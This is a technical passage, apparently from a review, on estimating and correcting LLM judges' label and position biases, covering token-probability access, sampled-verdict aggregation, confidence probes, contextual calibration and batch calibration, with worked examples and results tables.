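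A model that permits the setting may not return all the probabilities a judge's developer needs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All returned the probability of the token they printed, but most gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 mini still failed. For a choice between A and B, the printed token's probability is nearly enough, since if the judge prints A, B's probability is at most the remainder. For a score from 1 to 9, the developer needs the alternatives too, because the mean depends on how the remainder is divided.

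Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but has since withdrawn them from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug and was told that it was intentional and that Gemini 3 models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported losing them on 2.5 as well. The forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation and does not cover Gemini 4.

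According to *VERDI*, Anthropic's documentation showed no access to token probabilities for any version of Claude as of March 2026. In August, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) still listed Claude among the interfaces that don't provide them. It also listed OpenAI, but didn't mention the exceptions in OpenAI's own guide.

A developer can read the judgment distribution of some closed models by turning reasoning off, but this usually means using a weaker or older model. These probabilities are still a common baseline. *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026), for example, compares its own method with the rescaled probability of "yes" against "no". Claude, Gemini 3 and the strongest GPT-6 models give the developer only text, so the developer can either sample the judge repeatedly or ask it how sure it is.

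### Counting sampled verdicts

Running a reasoning judge several times on the same pair gives a direct estimate of the average over arguments. In the example above, about 60% of the runs would choose A. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.14 for 12 runs. It is also poor when the judge nearly always makes the same choice. A judge that chooses A in 95% of runs has a better than even chance of choosing it in all 12, and those votes would look the same as votes from a judge that always chooses A.

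The simplest way to combine the runs is a majority vote, which treats 5 to 4 the same as 9 to 0. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed using the full counts. They ran each judge up to 20 times per pair, half in each order, and allowed ties. If a, b and c are the votes for A, for B and for a tie, out of n, they calculate

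s = ½ ln((a + 1) / (b + 1)) and t = ln((c + 1) / (n + 1)).

The first number measures the margin. It is 0.09 for a vote of 5 to 4 and 1.15 for 9 to 0. The second rises with the share of ties. The model then makes the probabilities of A, a tie and B proportional to

exp(βs), exp(η + γt) and exp(−βs).

A small set of labelled pairs determines β, η and γ. The final verdict minimises the expected error, where mistaking A for B counts twice as much as mistaking either for a tie. The verdict is therefore A or B only if that option's probability is above one half, and a tie otherwise.

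With 12 samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched the consensus of human raters on 60.7% of Chinese-to-English translation pairs, compared with 53.9% for majority voting. On factuality pairs from RewardBench 2, it scored 56.6%, compared with 42.4% for majority voting. A tie counts as a third possible answer here, so these figures are not comparable with the agreement rates of Wang and colleagues. The method also beat majority voting on every RewardBench 2 task with two open reasoning models.

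Much of the gain seems to come from learning how often to call a tie. On the factuality pairs, 53.3% of the reference labels were ties, but the majority vote called a tie only about 6% of the time. On the Chinese translations, it called too many, about 49% against 18.3% in the human labels. The judges' own tie rates were unstable, and rewording the instruction moved Gemini's from 12.4% to 37.6%. A developer whose preference labels never contain ties would probably gain less.

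More samples helped only with a good aggregation method. Going from 4 to 12 samples raised the fitted method's factuality score from 53.6% to 56.6%, while the majority vote's score fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. Dadkhahi and colleagues found little improvement beyond 12. They also compared the judge with eight individual translation raters, testing each against the consensus of the others. The judge outperformed four of the raters with 2 samples and seven with 12.

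Fitting the parameters takes few labels, since the benefit levelled off after about 60 to 80 labelled pairs. But parameters fitted to translation pairs usually did not work well on RewardBench 2, and vice versa, so a new kind of task may need its own labels.

The main expense is running the judge. If each run takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 12 runs take 12,000 tokens per pair, compared with one token for an immediate verdict. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output and says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Its GPT-6 models do not accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on, so a developer cannot choose how varied the samples are or match the temperature of 0.5 that Dadkhahi and colleagues used.

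### Stated confidence and linear probes

A cheaper option is to have the judge add a confidence from 0 to 100 to its verdict, which adds only a few tokens. The results are mixed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a carefully designed confidence prompt now works better on GPT judges than G-Eval's probability-weighted score, reversing the earlier preference for token probabilities. GPT was the only closed model family on which a fair comparison was still possible. But Dadkhahi and colleagues found that their judges almost always reported high confidence, so the ratings did little to distinguish one verdict from another.

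A developer with access to the model's activations can also train a linear probe on them. Xie and colleagues trained a similar classifier to replace the judge's verdict. Radharapu and colleagues kept the verdict and trained a probe to predict whether it was correct. They used activations from the last token, at a layer around the middle of the network, after the judge had written out its reasoning and any doubts. They trained the probe on 4,000 labelled comparisons, minimising squared error.

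The table compares the expected calibration error of the probe, stated confidence, and the share of 10 samples that backed the majority verdict. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size, so lower is better.

| Judge and dataset | Stated confidence | Majority share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
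| Qwen 32B, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe had the lowest error for both judges on JudgeBench, which pairs correct responses with incorrect ones and was not part of the probe's training data. It used about a tenth as much compute as drawing 10 samples. Llama's poor results with sampling show that averaging over arguments does not make a judge calibrated, because the judge can reach the same wrong verdict repeatedly.

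Stated confidence looks good on RewardBench largely because the benchmark is easy, so high confidence is usually justified. Qwen was right on 94% of RewardBench pairs but only 67% of the human-preference pairs, and its confidence did not fall nearly as far as its accuracy. The probe was too cautious on RewardBench.

The probe was not much better than stated confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. This can be measured by the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On JudgeBench, it was 0.71 for the probe and 0.69 for stated confidence with Qwen, and 0.58 for both with Llama. So the probe mostly corrected the level of confidence. The probe was trained on 4,000 labels and the other methods used none, so fitting stated confidence to the same labels might close part of the gap. A standard confidence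 measure based on token probabilities scored 0.51 with both judges, almost no better than guessing.

The probe does not change the judge's verdicts, so it cannot raise agreement over a whole dataset, but it can help a developer decide which labels to keep. Verdicts given high confidence by the probe were correct more often than those with high stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. The probe needs activations that closed models do not expose, and a developer who fine-tunes the judge may have to retrain the probe.

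## The judge's preference for a label, and estimating it from empty inputs

If a judge's label prior gives "A" a probability of 0.7 when there are no responses to compare, the judge will probably favor A on real pairs too. Since this preference is for the label rather than either response, a developer can try to measure it once and correct every verdict for it.

### Where the preference comes from

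A model can give a label more probability because of the token that names it. In *Calibrate Before Use*, GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics and chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset was balanced. It tended to predict labels more often if their names were common on the web. Numbers have the same problem. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked several models to pick a random number from 1 to 10, and different models favoured different numbers.

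Position matters too, and the usual layout hides which of the two is at work, because the response shown first is always A. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, set out four arrangements that separate the letter from the position. Suppose that response 1 deserves log-odds of −0.4 on its merits, that the letter A adds 0.4 to its own log-odds, and that first place adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever letter stands there. If these effects simply add up, the judge gives the following:

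| Shown first | Shown second | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|
| A: response 1 | B: response 2 | −0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.0 |
| B: response 2 | A: response 1 | −0.4 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −1.0 |
| A: response 2 | B: response 1 | 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.8 |
| B: response 1 | A: response 2 | 0.4 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2 |

The effect of first place is half the gap between 1.0 and −1.0, which is 1.0, and the effect of the letter is half the sum of 1.0 and −0.2, which is 0.4. In the usual layout, the two effects always occur together and add up to a label prior of 1.4, so a developer who never changes the layout can correct for both with that one number.

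Whether the letters or the order of the responses has the larger effect depends on the test. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) measured both effects in a model already trained to resist them. On JudgeBench, the model's consistency was 79.0% when only the letters changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another set of response pairs for testing judges, it was 62.8% for letters and 66.9% for order.

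Which position a judge prefers also varies. On SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the second position, by 273 to 27. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore has to measure a model's label prior, rather than look it up, using the instruction and the kind of responses that the judge will be given.

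*Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) reports that the wording of the judge instruction has a large effect on the judge's preference for a label, and that searching for instructions that make its preferences more even brings its verdicts closer to human ones. Asking the judge to be fair is less reliable. When Li and colleagues told their six judges to ignore order, length and label, five became less consistent on average.

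Worked examples in the instruction also bias the model towards particular labels. In one test in *Calibrate Before Use*, a small version of GPT-3 was given three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, and it then labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In another, reversing the order of two examples cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. A judge whose last worked example ends in "B" could become biased towards B in the same way.

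Judges also have priors over scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) attributes a judge's tendency to choose each score to the content of the response, a general preference for that score, and a preference for its position in the list of scores the judge reads. The effect of position was statistically significant in 23 of 24 tests. Changing the temperature did not remove it, and neither did more reasoning. For one judge, a measure of the bias fell from 151 to 43 at medium reasoning effort but rose to 58 at high effort.

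### The prior-times-evidence assumption

To remove a label prior, a developer has to assume something about how it enters the verdict. The usual assumption is

p(y | x) ∝ π(y) × v(y, x),

where x is the judge's input, y is a label, π(y) is the label prior and v(y, x) is the support for that label in the responses. The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to sum to 1. With two labels, the log-odds of the verdict are then the log-odds of the prior plus the log-odds of the evidence. Dividing by the prior is the same as subtracting a constant from the log-odds.

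The constant often does not suit every pair that the developer corrects with it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the lean towards the first response was more than three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness, and more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. A single correction would be too weak for some of these groups and too strong for others. Averaging can also hide the lean on individual questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini had no significant lean overall, but it showed significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions.

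A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), notes that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. A constant prior would produce the same pattern, so this finding is not further evidence against one. For example, a constant lean of 0.5 towards A flips the verdict when the evidence for A is −0.3, but not when it is −2.

Li and colleagues doubt that the prior and the evidence simply multiply. They argue that the two may interact in more complicated ways, and that noise in the observed probabilities makes the true relationship hard to identify.

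Correcting the judge's prior doesn't change its standards for each score, even if the prior is estimated perfectly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, tested how much this matters for judges that scored the coherence of stories and summaries. They measured how often people gave each score, then rescaled the judge's probabilities to replace its prior with the human one. The average error against human scores fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on the stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the summaries. They concluded that the judge and the people had different standards for each score, and that this mattered more than the prior.

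The test needed human scores because nobody knows in advance how often people will give a 3 or a 5. Preferences between pairs are easier to predict, because people will prefer A about half the time if the developer shuffles the order within each pair.

### Contextual calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* introduced the simplest way to estimate the prior, which is to give the model an input with nothing in it. For a pairwise judge, the steps are:

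1. Keep the judge instruction, the labels and any worked examples as they are, and replace both responses with "N/A".
2. Read the probability of each label and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the estimated prior.
3. For each real pair, divide the probability of each label by its estimated prior.
4. Take the label with the largest result. If the probabilities themselves are needed, rescale the results to sum to 1.

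Suppose the empty input gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and a real pair gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Dividing the real pair's probabilities by the empty input's gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for A and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for B. After rescaling, A has 0.39 and B has 0.61, so the label changes from A to B. In log-odds of A over B, the same calculation is 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44.

With two labels, the procedure amounts to raising the threshold for A from 0.5 to 0.7. Only the verdicts where the judge gave A a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 change, from A to B. If the empty input was misleading and the judge had no preference for either label on real pairs, the developer has flipped those verdicts for no reason.

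The method needs no labelled data and only a few calls, but the developer must repeat them after any change to the instruction, the labels or the examples. In the original tests, it raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, though only two of the 11 datasets involved comparing two texts. The choice of empty input made some difference. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction and 74.2% with "N/A". Averaging the estimates from "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string raised it to 79.0%. Random keystrokes gave 79.3%, and the word "the" gave 69.1%.

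### Random words from the task's own texts

"N/A" cannot reveal a preference that comes from the task's vocabulary. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* by asking GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to label tweets as hateful or neutral. The model showed no preference for either label when given random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets. A judge that labels responses as safe or harmful might have the same problem if every response mentions drugs or weapons.

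Their remedy, domain-context calibration, builds the empty input from such words. The developer draws words at random from the task's unlabelled texts until the string is as long as an average text, then reads the label probabilities. The developer does this for 20 strings, averages the results, and divides by that average as before. For a pairwise judge, a string of random words replaces each response.

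On text classification, Fei and colleagues report average gains of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight. They traced the advantage over "N/A" to three changes, each of which helped GPT-J: replacing "N/A" with a single random English word, using longer strings, and taking the words from the task. "N/A" had pushed the model towards "positive" on sentiment tasks.

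One of their comparisons is closer to judging because it used an instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002, with a written task instruction. On three sets of tweets, the model's average score was 64.1 without correction, 56.7 when the correction was estimated from "N/A", and 68.1 when it was estimated from random words from the task.

Fei and colleagues divide the judge's label probabilities by the prior, but *Batch Calibration* describes their method as subtracting the prior from the scores. With two labels whose probabilities sum to 1, both rules give the same verdict, since A wins under either one if its probability exceeds its prior. They can disagree when the judge may also call a tie. Suppose the estimated priors are 0.60 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.03 for a tie, and a real pair gives 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. Subtraction picks B, which is 0.07 above its prior. Division picks the tie, because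 its probability is twice its prior. Under division, a label that the judge rarely uses can therefore win when its probability is only a few hundredths above its prior.

### When the empty input has a right answer

Both methods assume that the input contains no evidence for any label. This is plausible for a single text, but two texts have a relationship even if neither means anything. *Batch Calibration* gives the example of QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are replaced with "N/A", they match, which may make the model more likely to say "yes". Calibration then treats this reasonable response as a label prior and shifts real verdicts toward "no". Random words can also seem related by accident.

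These are the accuracies, in percent, for a smaller and a larger version of Google's PaLM 2, each with one worked example per label in its instruction:

| Task | Model | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (one text) | PaLM 2-S | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| | PaLM 2-L | 93.2 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| QNLI (two texts) | PaLM 2-S | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 |
| | PaLM 2-L | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 |
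| Duplicate questions (two texts) | PaLM 2-S | 63.9 | 65.6 | 53.9 |
| | PaLM 2-L | 82.6 | 81.2 | 78.3 |
| Average of 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| | PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 |

On QNLI, contextual calibration helped the larger model but left the smaller one not far above the 50% expected from guessing. So it can help on tasks that compare two texts, but a developer can't tell from the empty input alone whether it will.

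For a judge that must choose A or B, two copies of "N/A" are a fairer test than they are in QNLI, because neither response is better and an unbiased judge should give A and B equal probability. The estimate can still be wrong, because the judge has almost certainly never had to compare two non-answers in a real evaluation, and its preference for a label may be different when it compares two real essays. With random words, one string may also happen to look slightly better than the other.

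Allowing ties brings the QNLI problem back, because the correction penalises the tie label when the judge rightly calls two copies of "N/A" a tie. A good judge might give that empty pair a probability of 0.90 for a tie, 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B. If it then gives a real pair 0.80 for a tie, 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B, dividing these by the empty-pair probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes A the winner with a probability of 0.54.

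Pointwise scoring has a similar problem, because "N/A" is a bad response and deserves the lowest score. If the judge has a 0.001 probability of giving "N/A" a 9, dividing by that prior multiplies the probability of a 9 by a thousand for every real response. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 doesn't undo this, because it multiplies them all by the same factor.

### Tests on judges

Li and colleagues tested both methods on six judges that answered only A or B. They used RewardBench, MT-Bench and PreferenceBench, and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa after swapping the letters and the positions. For contextual calibration, they replaced the responses with "N/A". The table gives the average kappa over the three benchmarks:

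| Judge | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.311 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.236 | 0.201 | 0.266 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.775 | 0.727 | 0.684 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.407 | 0.365 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.754 | 0.721 |

Contextual calibration made all six judges less consistent on average, though it helped GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench. Calibrating with random words helped the three judges that were initially least consistent and hurt the other three. The gain for Qwen-14B is doubtful, because its intraclass correlation, another measure of consistency, fell from 0.676 to 0.639.

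Li and colleagues suggest that the methods did poorly because they were designed for a different bias, the one that worked examples create in text classification. The prior estimated from an empty input may not match the label preference a judge has when comparing real responses.

The same paper also reports agreement with the human votes in MT-Bench, leaving out ties and averaging over the swapped arrangements. These are the percentages:

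| Judge | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1 | 69.1 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 65.6 | 58.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen-72B | 81.3 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 81.2 | 81.9 |

Agreement fell by an average of 1.9 points with "N/A" and 0.8 points with random words. It rose for one judge with "N/A" and for two with random words, though one of those two gained less than 0.2 points. On RewardBench, where most reference labels come from a checked answer key, "N/A" again helped one judge, and random words helped three.

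For Llama-3-8B on MT-Bench, consistency and agreement with people moved in opposite directions. Contextual calibration lowered the model's consistency (kappa) from 0.144 to 0.056 but raised its agreement with people by 2 points. Calibrating with random words instead raised kappa to 0.253 but lowered agreement by 2.5 points, so choosing between the two methods by consistency would have meant choosing the one with lower agreement.

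Li and colleagues also compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where A was the right answer with its accuracy where B was right. A judge with a strong label prior does much better on one group than the other. On MT-Bench, contextual calibration increased this imbalance for Qwen-14B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and all three agreed with people less often. For these judges, the prior estimated from "N/A" must have been far too large or favoured the wrong label, which may explain why calibration did harm. The imbalance roughly halved for both Llama judges, but only Llama-3-8B agreed with people more often afterwards.

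The test may understate what contextual calibration can do, because it used "N/A" alone instead of averaging several empty inputs. The researchers who ran it were also proposing a competing method, and none of the six judges is recent. MT-Bench has 2,575 votes without ties, so changes of less than about a point could be chance. The 7.4-point loss for Qwen-14B with "N/A" and the 4-point loss for GPT-3.5 with random words are less likely to be. GPT-4o and Qwen-72B had little imbalance to correct, and neither method raised their agreement with people.

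## Batch calibration: estimating the preference from real comparisons

An empty input can give a misleading estimate of a judge's label prior, so a developer may prefer to estimate it from the real pairs. If each pair's responses appear in random order, people will prefer A about half the time, so a judge that gives A an average probability of 0.67 probably leans towards A. *Batch Calibration* treats that average as the label prior and removes it. The method needs no human labels and reuses the probabilities the judge has already produced.

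### The algorithm

For a pairwise judge, the steps are:

1. Run the judge on a batch of M real pairs and read the probability of each label for every pair.
2. Average each label's probability over the batch: p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ p(y | xᵢ). This is the estimated label prior.
3. For each pair, subtract p̄(y) from the probability of each label.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

Suppose a judge gives label A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20 on five pairs. The averages are 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. Subtracting them from the fourth pair's probabilities gives 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 for A and 0.40 − 0.33 = 0.07 for B, so the label changes from A to B. The other four labels stay the same.

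A pair's label now depends partly on the rest of the batch. If the last pair had scored 0.95 instead of 0.20, the average would be 0.82 and the third label would also change to B, although the third pair itself is unchanged.

### With two labels, only the threshold moves

Let p be the probability of A on one pair and m the batch average for A. After the subtraction, A's score is p − m and B's is (1 − p) − (1 − m) = m − p. A wins when p − m > m − p, that is, when p > m. Without the correction, A wins when p > 0.5. The correction therefore moves the threshold for A from 0.5 to the batch average.

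Dividing by the average instead of subtracting it gives the same threshold, since p/m > (1 − p)/(1 − m) also reduces to p > m.

Moving a threshold cannot make a judge better at telling good responses from bad. If the judge gives A a score of 0.8 on a pair where B is better and 0.7 on a pair where A is better, no threshold will classify both pairs correctly.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

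*Batch Calibration* describes the correction both as dividing by the prior and as subtracting its batch mean from each log-probability. These are the same only if the prior is a geometric mean, because averaging log-probabilities gives the logarithm of the geometric mean. The original experiments used log-probabilities, so a developer who averages ordinary probabilities is using a slightly different method and can get different labels.

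With two labels, averaging the log-probabilities amounts to subtracting the mean log-odds. In the batch of five, the mean log-odds are 1.00, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.73 instead of 0.67:

| Probability of A | Log-odds | Corrected with the mean probability | Corrected with the mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.90 (A) | 0.87 (A) |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 (A) | 0.77 (A) |
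| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.53 (A) | 0.46 (B) |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.42 (B) | 0.36 (B) |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.11 (B) | 0.08 (B) |

The third label is A under one rule and B under the other. The third column comes from dividing by 0.67 and 0.33 and rescaling, because soft labels must be probabilities and the algorithm's subtraction doesn't produce them.

If the judge's bias is a constant added to the log-odds, the mean log-odds estimate it better than the mean probability does. When each pair is shown in random order, every true log-odds value is equally likely to appear with either sign, so the true values average zero and only the constant remains. Suppose the true log-odds are 2 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half, and the bias adds 1. The reported values are then 3 and −1, which average 1. The corresponding probabilities, 0.95 and 0.27, average 0.61, or 0.45 in log-odds, so using the mean probability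 removes less than half of the bias. Under these assumptions, the mean probability always underestimates the bias.

A single extreme probability also distorts the mean log-odds more than the mean probability. If the judge had given the first pair 0.99999 instead of 0.95, the mean probability would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68, but the threshold based on log-odds would rise from 0.73 to 0.94 and flip the second label as well.

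The median avoids this sensitivity. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) sets the threshold at the median probability so that each position wins half of the comparisons. In the batch of five, the median is 0.70 whether the first pair scores 0.95 or 0.99999. When the order is random and the batch is large, the median also recovers a constant bias exactly.

### Counting the labels that change

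Raising the threshold from 0.5 to m changes only the labels of pairs with a probability between those two numbers, and it changes all of them from A to B. The change in agreement is therefore

(wrong labels corrected − right labels spoiled) / all pairs.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 pairs fall between 0.50 and 0.67. Agreement rises by 2 percentage points if people prefer B in 70 of them and A in 50, and falls by 2 points if those counts are reversed. A developer with a small budget for human labels can learn the most by labeling these pairs, since the correction doesn't change the judge's choice in any of the others.

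Removing the lean can raise consistency much more than it raises agreement with people. Suppose the lean is constant, and on 200 of 1,000 pairs the responses are so close that the judge picks A in either order. Removing the lean makes the judge consistent on all 200, raising consistency from 80% to 100%. By always answering A, the judge matched people on half of those pairs. If its new choices match people on 60% of them, overall agreement rises by only 2 percentage points. A figure not far above 50% is plausible because these pairs are the hardest for the judge.

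The correction also changes few verdicts when a judge gives almost all of them a probability above 0.999, as many judges do after reasoning, because hardly any pairs are then near the threshold.

### Running estimates and adjustable strength

A developer who needs labels before the whole batch is ready can update the estimate as pairs arrive. After n mini-batches, the next one changes the running estimate to

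new estimate = n/(n + 1) × old estimate + 1/(n + 1) × latest mini-batch mean.

If the mini-batch means for A are 0.60, 0.72 and 0.69, the running estimates are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.67. A pair with a probability of 0.65 would get the label A in the first mini-batch and B in the third. A developer building a preference dataset has little reason to accept this inconsistency, because they can wait and compute one average at the end, as in the original experiments.

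*Batch Calibration* also adds a strength parameter γ, which multiplies the prior before the subtraction. With two labels and ordinary probabilities, the threshold becomes

0.5 + γ(m − 0.5).

A strength of 0 leaves the judge uncorrected, and 1 gives the standard method. With m at 0.67, a strength of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.585 and a strength of 2 puts it at 0.84. The developer tries values from −5 to 5 and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy on labelled examples. With two labels, this amounts to using those examples to choose the threshold.

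Learning the strength from 128 labelled examples per class raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smaller of two Google models in the test, from 74.3% to 75.3%. It helped on six tasks, made no difference on two and hurt on five. The average gain came from two tasks, and average accuracy on the other eleven fell. One of the two, CommitmentBank, has only 56 test examples, so its 8.9-point improvement amounts to five more correct answers.

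### The original tests

The original tests date from 2023 and involved no judging. They covered 13 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one text follows from another. The model saw one worked example per class, and the results average over five choices of examples. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | PaLM 2-S, uncorrected | PaLM 2-S, corrected | PaLM 2-L, uncorrected | PaLM 2-L, corrected |
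|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.6 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.8 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 81.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 | 87.9 |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (WiC) | 50.7 | 61.1 | 51.4 | 64.8 |
| CommitmentBank | 45.7 | 78.2 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 66.4 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 63.9 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 81.1 |

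Both averages are higher than those from "N/A" or random words.

The smaller model did not lose accuracy on any task, but its average gain falls from 8.2 to 6.2 points without the CommitmentBank task. The larger model lost about 3 points each on MRPC and QQP, and 1.6 on a set of 100 questions about cause and effect.

Much of what the method removes seems to be a preference for particular label names. On one task, the smaller model's accuracy ranged from 65.3 to 81.2% across ten pairs of label names, including emoji. After the correction, it ranged from 70.0 to 84.1%, and the average rose by about 10 points.

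The gain was far smaller when the model saw no worked examples, which is how most developers use a judge. In a single run of PaLM 2-S with instructions only, average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, but accuracy fell on several tasks. It dropped by 17.8 points on CommitmentBank, by about 4 each on MRPC and QQP, and by 2.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

A likely reason for these losses is that the correct answers in those four tasks are less evenly split than in the other nine. For example, about two-thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model may be right to answer "paraphrase" more than half the time. Despite the uneven split, the smaller model gained on all four tasks when it had worked examples, probably because its label prior was strong enough that even an inexact correction helped.

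Batch calibration came close to its full accuracy with about 10 unlabelled examples, while a rival method that fits a cluster of outputs for each label needed more than 500. But 10 examples give only a rough estimate of the judge's preference. If a judge's probabilities vary as much as those in the batch of five, the standard error of the mean is about 0.09 with 10 pairs, 0.03 with 100 and under 0.01 with 1,000. Developers who label preference data usually have thousands of pairs, so they can use a much larger batch.

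### What must be true of the preference data

In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) derive batch calibration for preference labels from random ordering. They take the difference in quality between two texts to be α(p − β), where p is the judge's probability and β is the probability that means "no difference". Two texts drawn at random have an expected difference of zero, so the average of α(p − β) must also be zero, and β is therefore the batch mean of p. When the number of calls is limited, they prefer this to judging each pair in both orders, which doubles that number.

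The conclusion fails if the order is not random. Suppose a developer always shows the stronger model's response first, as A, to a judge that has no label prior and whose probabilities exactly match human preferences. The judge gives A a probability of 0.9 on 60 pairs, 0.7 on 20 and 0.2 on 20, so the batch mean is 0.72. The correction changes the verdict from A to B on the 20 pairs at 0.7, where people prefer A in 14 and B in 6. Agreement with people drops from 84% to 76% because the correction treats the stronger model's real advantage as bias. Shuffling the order within each pair before judging prevents this and requires no extra judge calls.

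Shuffling makes the true labels nearly balanced in a large batch, but not necessarily in a small one. If people are equally likely to prefer either position, 10 pairs still have an 11% chance of splitting 8 to 2 or worse.

Shuffling also cannot balance labels that do not refer to a position. Suppose a judge decides whether each of 100 responses meets a criterion, and 90 of them do. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on 50 of those, 0.80 on the other 40, and 0.10 on the 10 that fail. All 100 verdicts are right. But the average probability of "yes" is 0.805, so the correction changes the 40 verdicts at 0.80 to "no", which is wrong. Scores from 1 to 9 and tie labels have the same problem, because one cannot assume that each is right equally often. A developer who allows ties could correct only the balance between A and B and leave the probability of a tie unchanged.

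The last assumption is that the bias is the same for every pair. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds of A on English pairs and nothing on Hindi pairs, and the batch has equal numbers of each. The mean log-odds are 0.5. Subtracting this leaves English pairs with a bias of 0.5 towards A and gives Hindi pairs a new bias of 0.5 towards B, so the average size of the bias is still 0.5. If the biases had been 1 and −1, the batch mean would have been zero and the method would have made no correction.

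A developer who knows which groups differ can estimate a prior for each, as long as every group is large enough and the order is randomized within each group. Bias that depends on something the developer has not measured will remain.

### Evidence from judges

No published test seems to check batch calibration of a pairwise judge against human preference labels. The closest tested method is the half-and-half threshold. Liusie and colleagues applied it to FlanT5 and Llama 2 judges that compared summaries, dialogue responses and other texts, and measured how well the resulting rankings correlated with human ratings. They report that the threshold can improve the rankings, especially when the judge has a large bias or makes only some of the possible comparisons. If the judge makes every comparison in both orders, each response appears equally often in the favoured position, which leaves less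 bias to correct.

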